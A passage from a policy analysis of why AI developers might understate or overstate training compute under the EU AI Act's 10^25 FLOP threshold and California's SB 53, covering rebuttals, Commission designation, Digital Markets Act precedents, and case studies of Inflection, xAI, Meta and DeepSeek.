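| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 84 |

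The number of models above the EU threshold rises faster each year, but much of the growth is in models far above it. The number trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP grows fairly steadily, by about 15 a year.

Only some of the 84 models in 2028 would be close to the threshold. Kumar and Manning's central assumption is that each tenfold step up in model size receives ten times as much total compute, which means roughly the same number of models in each step. If the 84 models are spread this way, about 25 would be between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, including about 10 below 1.3 × 10^25. These counts are cumulative, and in a single year only about two new models would fall within 30% of the threshold, and four or five within a factor of two.

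These numbers are rough. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules won't apply to models released only in other places, such as China, and may not apply to some image and video models. The database also misses less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for models much smaller than the largest ones. Several of the models near the threshold will come from companies that already have larger models and comply with the rules. In any one year, the developers with a serious motive to understate compute could well number in the low single digits, few enough for the AI Office to examine closely if it knew which they were.

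The forecast also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments for thresholds. They favor training compute partly because it tracks cost, so the rules apply to developers who can afford to comply. That assumption was safe when, as the Commission wrote in 2024, only "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models. It becomes less safe as compute gets cheaper and less wealthy developers pass 10^25.

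### Getting under the line lawfully

A developer can avoid the duties without lying by training with less compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models, lists "gamification" among the likely consequences of compute thresholds. Developers might hold down their training compute and improve the model in other ways, such as using better data or training on the output of a stronger model. They might also limit the biological data they use, because Biden's executive order had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on such data.

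Cohere has an interest in this debate because it would be subject to the rules if its models grew large enough. Hooker, who argued that thresholds could soon be obsolete, headed Cohere's research arm, which published the paper. The paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks. It cites small models that outperform much bigger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beating the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, but a small model can use a lot of compute if it is trained on a lot of text. Still, the warning is plausible, and it comes from people who know how developers plan their training.

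Lawful ways of staying under the threshold affect the motive to report a false figure, although Cohere was not warning about false figures. If a developer can get under the threshold by stopping training slightly early, the most it can gain by lying is the value it would lose by stopping early. The developer of the invented model, for instance, could stop at 26 trillion tokens and accept a slightly weaker model. If it values that loss of quality at €500,000 and the maximum fine is €15 million, the break-even probability for lying falls from 20% to about 3%.

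Developers barely over a reporting threshold would lose the least by training less, and their lies would also be the most believable. A developer that expects to cross the threshold will therefore usually do better to train a slightly smaller model and report its compute honestly. A developer that discovers the crossing only after training has already paid for the compute and has the stronger model. It would have to throw away part of its work to comply by shrinking the model, whereas it would lose nothing up front by reporting a lower figure. The motive to underreport is strongest in this situation, which can easily arise by accident, for example because the chips ran more efficiently than planned.

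Lawfully staying below the threshold also becomes a greater disadvantage over time. If competitors double their training compute every six months, a developer that stays below 10^25 falls further behind with each new model unless it finds other ways to keep up.

### Classification and silence

The third premise fails if the Commission classifies the model anyway, which it can do because of the model's capabilities or impact even if the compute is below 10^25 FLOP. An unusually capable model might therefore not escape the duties by reporting a low figure, though an obscure or mediocre one probably would.

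The fourth premise depends on how many people know how much compute the training took. The engineers who ran it and the people who paid for it know roughly, and any of them could tell a regulator. In California, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, SB 53 requires companies to give employees a confidential way to report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation. An outright false figure is therefore hard to keep secret. Favourable counting is much easier, because nobody has to lie. Staff who see a low estimate may assume, perhaps correctly, that the lawyers chose a permissible method.

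### How the motive differs between developers

The largest AI companies have the least reason to understate the compute of their leading models, which are too far above the EU threshold to be plausibly reported as below it. They have also mostly accepted the systemic-risk classification in public. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, that chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. A large company could still be tempted to understate the compute of a smaller model near the threshold, but it already has the staff and procedures to comply, and it risks a far larger fine than a small company does.

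Mid-sized European developers have more reason to underreport. Their training runs are more likely to be near 10^25 FLOP, the duties would take a larger share of their budgets, and they may be crossing the threshold for the first time. But they also have more to lose in the EU, since it is likely to be their main market and a withdrawal there could put them out of business. The Commission has tried to make honest reporting easier for newcomers, and those that expect patient treatment have less to gain by underreporting. It promises "particular consideration" to developers that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, and it encourages informal contact with the AI Office during training.

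Chinese developers that publish their models' weights have different incentives. The Act applies to them if they put a model on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public repository for download there. If a model that qualifies for the open-source exemption crosses the threshold, its developer loses the exemption and, if based outside the EU, must appoint a representative there. Crossing the threshold therefore adds more obligations for this developer than for a developer of closed models, which needs the representative and the documentation in any case. The exemption is narrow, though. A developer that bans commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify and so has no exemption to lose.

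The threat of a fine also varies among Chinese developers. A company with no staff or property in the EU may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company with paying customers in Europe has more to fear. Open weights make a false compute figure harder to report, because anyone can count the parameters. The developer could understate only the amount of training text or the compute used for other steps. It might also avoid having to report at all by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. The Commission would then hold any company that built the model into a product for the EU market responsible for the model.

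### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies start from an existing model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the legal provider of the modified model if its own training compute exceeds one third of the compute used for the original. If the original poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifying company then has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

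Whether the company exceeds the limit depends on both its own compute and the original model's. Suppose it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model whose developer has not published its training compute. If the company estimates the original's compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, 10^25, and the company is below it. If it estimates 2.4 × 10^25, the limit is 8 × 10^24 and the company is above it. The company can therefore benefit by understating its own compute or by overstating the original model's. Overstating the original's is safer because the company can say it had to guess.

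If the company can't know or estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The company in this example would be well over the limit if it said it couldn't estimate the original's compute, so it has a reason to produce an estimate and to make it high.

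The rule also seems to have a gap. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't the provider, and the first company stayed below the threshold. Apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only "indicative", so the Commission could decide that the change was significant enough to make the second company responsible. If the second company was working on the first one's behalf, the Commission would count that work as the original developer's own.

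For now this affects few companies. A third of Grok 4's estimated compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company that could pay for that much compute would probably train its own model. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the criterion, but it expects the number to grow.

### Why the motive is weaker under American state laws

Because of revenue conditions in American state laws, many developers that would otherwise gain by understating compute have little reason to do so. A start-up below California's revenue limit is already exempt from the heavier duties, so reporting less compute would free it only from the lighter ones. These include the transparency report that, according to the law firm ZwillGen, every developer must publish when it releases a model covered by SB 53.

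A developer with revenues above $500 million would escape more duties by reporting less compute, but it can afford to comply. The Future Society estimated that compliance in the EU would cost only 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The developer's revenue is also harder to misstate than its compute, because accountants and tax authorities also see it.

A company that would save $3 million by underreporting its compute to avoid regulatory duties could pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation and still be $2 million ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. Unless the state counted several violations, the fine alone wouldn't deter the company, and deterrence would depend mostly on the risk to its reputation.

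A large developer close to the Californian threshold faces another obstacle to understating its compute if it also sells in Europe. Its model is about ten times over the EU threshold, so it should already have given the Commission a compute figure. If it acted in California as if its compute were lower, it would contradict what it told the Commission, although the Commission keeps such information confidential and the Californian authorities might never see it.

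## Contesting the classification instead of understating

A developer whose fairly weak model has crossed the EU threshold can report the true compute and argue that the model shouldn't count as posing systemic risk, rather than accept the extra duties or hide the compute. This argument is called a rebuttal because it challenges the AI Act's presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. If rebuttals were quick and predictable, such a developer would have little reason to lie about its compute.

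### How a rebuttal works

Article 52(2), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act site, requires the developer to send its arguments with the notification. They have to be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines describe what happens next:

1. The Commission examines the arguments and the evidence.
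2. If it intends to reject them, it sends the developer a draft of the decision. The developer can reply and can see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so a file that leaves the question open isn't enough.

The most obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it falls short of the most advanced models. Without such capabilities, it can't pose systemic risk in the legal sense, even if it might do other harm. The developer would support this argument with scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. If training hasn't finished, the developer can forecast the scores with a scaling analysis, for example by training smaller versions of the model, measuring how their scores rise with compute and extending the trend to full size. The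 Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, parameter count, training techniques and expected tool use, as well as the amount and preparation of its training data.

A developer can instead concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it should escape the classification because it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most natural version of this argument, which relies on existing or planned safeguards. It considers that the model still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce.

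It may be hard to distinguish a safeguard from a characteristic of the model. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons has added a safeguard. Another developer might remove the relevant biology from the training data and say that its model never gained the ability. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, so the second developer has the better case. It would probably still have to show that its model is behind the leading ones in general, not just in biology.

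If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it notifies the developer of its decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision and reject the arguments.

### A standard that rises over time

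Rebuttals are most useful to developers slightly above the threshold, because the European Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability. A Commission Q&A equates it with the state of the art "at any given point in time". As the leading models improve, a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly 50 times as much. A developer with mediocre benchmark scores therefore has a much better case now than it would have had when the EU drafted the Act, although a small amount of compute can still produce a very capable model, for instance through distillation.

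The Commission makes this comparison as of the time of notification. The rising standard therefore helps developers that notify later, but a model classified in 2025 does not automatically lose its classification when it becomes outdated. Article 52(5) lets developers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated on the basis of their capabilities or impact. It gives no such right to a developer whose model was classified because of its compute and whose rebuttal failed.

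It is also unclear how far behind the most advanced models a model has to be. The guidelines name no benchmark score and don't say whether "most advanced" means the best three models or the best thirty. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and most of those can't be among the most advanced in any ordinary sense. The Commission could accept dozens of rebuttals, although the Act calls them exceptional. It could also read "most advanced" broadly and reject most of them, or raise the threshold. A developer deciding today whether to notify can't know which the Commission will do.

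Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds this uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. That flexibility can also favour the developer, which chooses much of the evidence. Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers' own criteria still partly define "frontier", and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. A developer rebutting its model's classification could therefore stop testing before it found the model's best performance.

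### What contesting costs

Sending a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties. They apply from when the model meets the threshold until the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission took four months to decide, a developer could complete a four-month evaluation by the time it learned that it hadn't needed one.

A developer can avoid some of this by notifying the Commission before training, because the extra duties start only when the model crosses the threshold. The hypothetical model from earlier, with a planned total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, wouldn't cross until it had used about 95% of its compute. If its developer notified before pre-training began, the Commission might decide before the extra duties applied. However, the developer would have to rely on forecasts, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

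A developer that crosses the threshold by accident has real benchmark results, which are better evidence, but the duties already apply and it has two weeks to prepare its case. It also has the strongest motive to understate its compute.

Contesting the classification reveals far more than staying silent, but not much more than complying. Developers treat architecture and training techniques as trade secrets, and a convincing rebuttal would reveal a good deal about both, though only to the Commission, which must respect business secrets. A developer that accepted the classification would have to put much of the same information in its technical documentation and hand it over on request. Contesting also rules out understating later, because a developer that has notified the Commission of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can't go back and claim 9.3 × 10^24 if it loses the argument.

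The smaller company from the earlier penalty calculation shows how much the option of contesting might change. With €3 million to save and a maximum fine of €15 million, it broke even at a 20% chance of being fined. Suppose that it could contest instead, and that by the time of a decision it would have spent €1 million on compliance, leaving €2 million to save. The value of contesting depends on its chance of success:

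| Chance that the Commission accepts | Average saving from contesting | Understating pays more if the chance of a fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.2 million | 19% |
| 50% | €1 million | 13% |
| 90% | €1.8 million | 8% |

These figures are invented and leave out the cost of preparing the case. They suggest that contesting the classification greatly weakens the motive to understate for the developer of a plainly weak model, but hardly at all for the developer of a strong one. The motive would disappear only if acceptance were certain and immediate.

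### Why a low figure still helps above the threshold

When the Commission judges a rebuttal, it considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer that notifies the Commission and contests the classification therefore still benefits from reporting a lower figure. If the true total is 1.9 × 10^25, a report of 1.5 × 10^25 would be within the 30% margin for estimates and would put the model 50% above the threshold instead of 90%. Favourable counting might be enough to produce that difference.

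However, an outright false figure is risky because the rest of the file can expose it. Suppose the model is dense, with 100 billion parameters, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, but the developer reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also supplies the parameter and token counts, the Commission can multiply the two counts together and then by 6 to get 1.8 × 10^25. The developer could omit the counts, since the Commission only advises including them, but that would weaken its case, and it has the burden of proof.

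In a rebuttal, capabilities are easier to understate than compute. A developer could choose the benchmarks on which its model does worst, or test the model without the tools that customers will give it. It could also make a pessimistic forecast that nobody can check until training ends. Good results after release might expose the understatement, and the Commission could then reverse its decision. But the guidelines don't specify whether the duties would apply retroactively from the day the model crossed the threshold. If they didn't, a developer that reported its compute truthfully but understated its model's capabilities would risk less than one that hid the compute. Some developers might then submit misleading accounts of what their models can do instead of false compute figures.

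### Designation as a backstop

If a developer neither notifies nor contests, the Commission can still impose the classification by designating the model. Article 52(4) allows this for models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if their training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission uses criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, its benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

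Article 52(1) instead covers a developer that should have notified the Commission but didn't. The two kinds of designation have very different consequences for the period before the Commission's decision. The table uses an example in which a model was finished on 1 March and the Commission announced its decision on 1 December.

| What happened | When the extra duties begin | What the developer can do afterwards |
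|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the threshold on 1 March; the developer notified and contested, and the Commission rejected the arguments | 1 March | Challenge the decision in court |
| The same, but the Commission accepted the arguments | 1 March, ending on 1 December | Notify again if the facts change |
| The model stayed below the threshold; the Commission designated it for its capabilities or impact | 1 December | Ask for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
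| The model crossed the threshold on 1 March; the developer never notified, and the Commission designated it | 1 March | Challenge the decision in court; it may also face a fine |

In the last case, the developer has been in breach for nine months before the Commission contacts it. In the third, the developer has done nothing wrong, because the duties didn't apply until the Commission notified it of the decision.

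The Commission can designate a model for its capabilities without proving how much compute the developer used. If a supposedly small model performs as well as the leading ones, its performance can justify the classification. But this kind of designation applies only from the date it is made. A developer that had falsely put its model below the threshold would start complying in December and keep its savings from the previous nine months, unless the Commission could also show that the true figure was above 10^25.

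An accepted rebuttal doesn't protect a developer permanently, because the Commission can later designate the same model under Article 52(4), for instance if its impact turns out to be much larger than expected.

### How similar arguments fared under the Digital Markets Act

The EU already applies almost the same procedure to online platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services stand between businesses and their customers. A company above certain size thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper and must notify the Commission within two months. It may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception, but Article 3(5) lets the Commission reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption (*Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, Wolters Kluwer).

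The guidelines on the AI Act use the same test for developers who say that their models lack high-impact capabilities. The word "manifestly" doesn't appear in Article 52, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a developer could argue that the Commission's test is too strict. That argument might not help much, since Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk, which sounds at least as demanding.

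ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the first company to test the DMA's version in court. It notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued, among other things, that its market value came mostly from Asia and that people who used TikTok also used rival networks. The Commission designated it two months later. The EU's General Court (2024) dismissed ByteDance's challenge, case T-1077/23, on 17 July 2024.

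ByteDance's turnover in the EU was below the DMA's threshold of €7.5 billion a year, but its worldwide value was above the alternative threshold of €75 billion. The General Court held, contrary to the Commission, that a company could in principle use low EU turnover to show that its worldwide value exaggerated its position in Europe. But it rejected ByteDance's argument because the company hadn't proved that something prevented it from using its wealth there. The court also gave little weight to the overlap between TikTok's users and those of other networks. Most of TikTok's users had been on Facebook and Instagram before TikTok arrived, so one would expect them to use TikTok alongside those networks.

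According to the court, a company has to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. It also can't bring evidence to court that it could have given the Commission in its rebuttal but didn't. The second rule would be hard on AI developers if the courts applied it to them, because they have two weeks to notify and may have only forecasts by then. A platform has two months and can see its user numbers growing long before the deadline.

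The right to be heard didn't help ByteDance much either. The Commission sent its preliminary views ten days after the notification, and its final decision included points missing from those views. The General Court acknowledged that the Commission hadn't told ByteDance of its view that the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services, but let the decision stand because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

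ByteDance appealed, arguing that the DMA should require only enough evidence to justify a fuller investigation. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the EU's highest court, recommended that the court reject the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) places Biondi's standard between the mere doubts that ByteDance thought sufficient and the near certainty that the DMA's wording seemed to require. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the coming months.

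Other companies' rebuttals succeeded. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its internet browser outright in 2023. It opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and its advertising business) before deciding not to designate them. The DMA provides for these longer inquiries when a company has raised serious doubts but hasn't settled the matter. Wolters Kluwer reports that every company whose rebuttal led to a market investigation avoided designation for the service in question.

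At the ByteDance hearing, the Commission explained that it skips the DMA's investigation when an argument clearly deserves to succeed. Article 52 of the AI Act provides for no such investigation, only acceptance or rejection, so a developer with a promising but incomplete case would have to hope that the Commission asked for more evidence. The DMA's record therefore probably makes rebuttals look more promising than they will be for AI developers, at least for those with the kind of incomplete case that succeeded for Apple and Microsoft.

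On the other hand, AI developers have a simpler point to prove. Whether a service is an "important gateway" between businesses and customers is a matter of judgement, and it was the central issue for browsers, whereas benchmarks allow a fairly direct comparison between models. Being close to the threshold may also help. ByteDance was far above the DMA's thresholds and still growing, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, while a developer whose model used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is just above the compute threshold and falling behind the leaders.

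Competitors may be able to challenge a decision not to classify. Opera, which makes a competing browser, sued the Commission for declining to designate Edge. The General Court ruled on 2 September 2026, and InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists among the issues whether a competitor could bring such a case. If competitors can, an AI developer that wins its argument with the Commission might have to defend the result against a company that still bears the full duties.

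### No public decisions so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither a list nor any decision on a rebuttal. It may have decided rebuttals privately, or developers may not have submitted any.

In its other early enforcement work, the Commission also withheld the names of the developers that received the AI Office's first formal requests for information. The office sent the requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. A senior official reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers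 of some of the most advanced models.

Published decisions would most help developers of weak models. From a few acceptances that gave reasons, they could learn what evidence was enough and how long the process took, which would make honest notification less risky. The list would help outsiders only if they could read it alongside those decisions. A model that probably used more than 10^25 FLOP could be missing from the list because its developer had successfully contested the classification or had never notified the Commission.

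## Who gains by claiming more

Many developers publicly advertise how much compute they used, although a developer contesting its classification wants its model to look modest. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, gives one reason to advertise. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, told prospective shareholders that for complex tasks compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". An investor who believes this will pay more for a company that claims more compute.

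Customers may also take a large training run as a sign of a capable model, and researchers looking for a job want to work where there are plenty of chips. Rivals may drop out if competing looks too expensive. But the European Commission keeps notifications confidential, so none of these people would see them. A developer that overstated its compute in a notification would impress only a few officials, and might take on duties it could have avoided.

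One small exception is that a start-up might like to appear beside Google on the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish. But a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would get the same listing as one trained with fifty times as much, so the list gives no reason to exaggerate beyond the threshold. Developers therefore have a motive to overstate compute mainly in public claims.

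### Inflection: about 10^25

Inflection AI, a Californian start-up with a chatbot called Pi, announced its second large model on 22 November 2023. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) reports that the company trained the model on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 8-bit format, using about 10^25 FLOP. Inflection said this put the model in the same "training compute class" as PaLM 2 Large, then Google's flagship, and that its model did better than Google's on most standard tests.

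The hardware makes the claim plausible. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, so 5,000 of them would take 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at full speed, about a month at 40% utilisation, and about two months at 20%. Inflection had the time, since Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* put its cluster at over 3,500 H100s already in June 2023.

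Outsiders can't check Inflection's claim much further, because the company didn't disclose the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the training time. The comparison with Google is also loose. Google hadn't published PaLM 2's compute, although CNBC had reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which give 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough to 10^25 to count as the same "class".

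Inflection had researchers and investors to impress. Its announcement ends by inviting researchers to join as the company scales "100x from here". insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) reported that in June Inflection had announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s alongside a $1.3 billion funding round. The company called the cluster's 22 exaFLOPS (22 × 10^18 operations per second) "staggering" and added that the number would be higher at lower precision. Inflection was still installing these chips, and it trained Inflection-2 on less than a quarter of them. Some of the investors would have been hard to fool, though, including Nvidia, which had sold Inflection the chips.

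In the announcement, Inflection also called its model the best in the world "for its compute class". That claim is more impressive if the compute figure is smaller, which gave the company a reason not to exaggerate, and there is no evidence that it did. Inflection did not have to consider the EU threshold, because negotiators agreed on the AI Act only in December 2023. A developer that wrote "about 10^25" today would be telling the Commission that it might have to submit a notification.

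### xAI: ten times what?

xAI has advertised multiples instead of totals. When it finished pre-training Grok 3, Musk wrote that it had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch in February 2025, xAI's researchers put it at 10 to 15 times, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The company's own launch post kept the factor of ten but compared Grok 3 with earlier leading models in general. xAI hadn't published a compute figure for Grok 2, so none of these statements gives a total.

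The claims about Grok 4 are harder to reconcile. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using a cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, "at pretraining scale". The training used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The post doesn't specify who had used it previously, or for what, and other accounts filled the gap differently:

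- Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Grok 4 took ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 3.
- Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model, according to R&D World.
- Musk spoke of training as a whole. He claimed a tenfold rise from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4, or "100 times more training than Grok 2".

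Suppose pre-training took 100 units of compute for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and reinforcement learning rose from 10 units to 100. Reinforcement learning would then have grown tenfold and matched pre-training, but total compute would have risen only from 110 units to 200. If Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, Grok 4 would have used about 18 times as much as Grok 2, and Musk's figure of 100 times would be more than five times too high.

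The number of chips also counts against Musk's version. xAI had about 100,000 for Grok 3 and 200,000 for Grok 4. With twice as many chips running at the same rate, ten times the compute takes five times as long. The two launches were 20 weeks apart, so if xAI did all the new training in that time, it must have trained Grok 3 in four weeks. It may have started earlier or switched to a faster number format. The tenfold rise may also include better methods, since xAI claimed a sixfold gain in training efficiency, which with twice the chips would give a twelvefold rise. The laws, however, count operations regardless of how efficiently a developer uses them.

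Of the public claims examined here, Musk's is the most likely to be exaggerated, if by "training" he meant total operations. Nobody can show that it is false, because xAI gave no FLOP figure and didn't define the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that xAI's statements, on which it largely relied, are "often vague".

An inflated multiple can also make an older model look smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that was 100 times Grok 2's compute, Grok 2 took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If it was 18 times, Grok 2 took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold.

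### Meta: a figure people can check

Meta took the opposite approach with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It published the model's training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, along with the number of parameters (405 billion) and training tokens (15.6 trillion), from which outsiders can calculate the same total. The weights are public, so outsiders can count the parameters themselves and have to trust Meta only on the number of tokens.

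Meta also advertised a multiple, claiming almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. That model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the true multiple is about 45. Meta rounded generously, but any reader can see that. The total compute Meta reported is nearly four times the EU threshold and, judging by the detailed calculation from Erben and colleagues, slightly low if anything.

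### When a small figure impresses

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous for how little compute it used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The report puts the cost at $5.576 million. In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as they had planned to buy.

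DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to calculate the compute in two ways. The model's size and data give 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the reported hours, so the two figures agree if utilisation was 33%. That is ordinary compared with other openly documented models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, provides the figures for Apertus, a Swiss model, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

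| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute from the formula | Reported chip-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 30.8 million (H100) | 35% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 million (H200) | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 million (H800) | 33% |
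| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 million (H100) | 24% |

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit and reached only about 17% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. Slow links between chips would help to explain this low utilisation.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with its own formulas, predicting 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. But all these checks rely on DeepSeek's own description of its training. They show that the numbers are consistent with each other, but a careful developer could also make false numbers consistent. For V3 to have reached the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train it on 45 trillion tokens for about 8.5 million chip-hours and then understate both numbers by two thirds.

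The cost figure is much easier to misread. DeepSeek got $5.576 million by multiplying the hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, although it describes the cluster as its own. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the total, adapting the model to longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek wrote that it had left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and, as Casper and colleagues noted, the training of the parent model, a DeepSeek reasoning model. The figure is an estimate of what the final training would cost to repeat, so these omissions don't make it false, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model.

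MiniMax, another Chinese company, has an even smaller headline figure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* says the reinforcement learning for its M1 model cost $0.53 million, using 512 H800s for three weeks. Before that, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so this earlier stage took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 35% utilisation. The $0.53 million therefore covers roughly an eighth of the compute used in the two stages, and none of the compute used to train the original model.

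A company that sells itself on scale has to choose between reporting a high compute figure to impress investors and reporting a low one to stay below a threshold. A company that sells itself on efficiency can report a low figure for both purposes.

### Why people doubted DeepSeek

American export controls gave DeepSeek another possible reason to understate its training compute. The United States stopped sales of the H100 to China in 2022 and of the H800 in 2023. A Chinese company that had trained on smuggled H100s would be unlikely to say so, and might also report fewer GPU hours than it used, so that its legal chips could account for the total.

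In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of US export controls. He offered no evidence, and his company sold training data to DeepSeek's American rivals. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules, and later said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an interest too, since it wanted to keep selling to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports the controls and so had little reason to defend DeepSeek, but he wrote that the cost of its V3 model was about what he would expect given the industry's falling costs.

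The accusation and the technical report could both be true. Wang was describing how many chips the company had, while the report covers 2,048 chips that ran for about two months. A company with 50,000 chips could have used 4% of them for the final training run and the rest for the experiments the report leaves out. Wang's claim is relevant to whether DeepSeek broke export law and to the full cost of its research, but it is only weak evidence that V3's training compute was higher than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

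### Reporting high to a regulator

Caution is the most respectable reason a developer can still have for giving a regulator a high figure. A developer's best estimate might be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it may not be confident in its records. It would pay for duties it may not have if it notified the Commission, but it would risk a fine for negligence if it stayed silent and the true figure was over the threshold.

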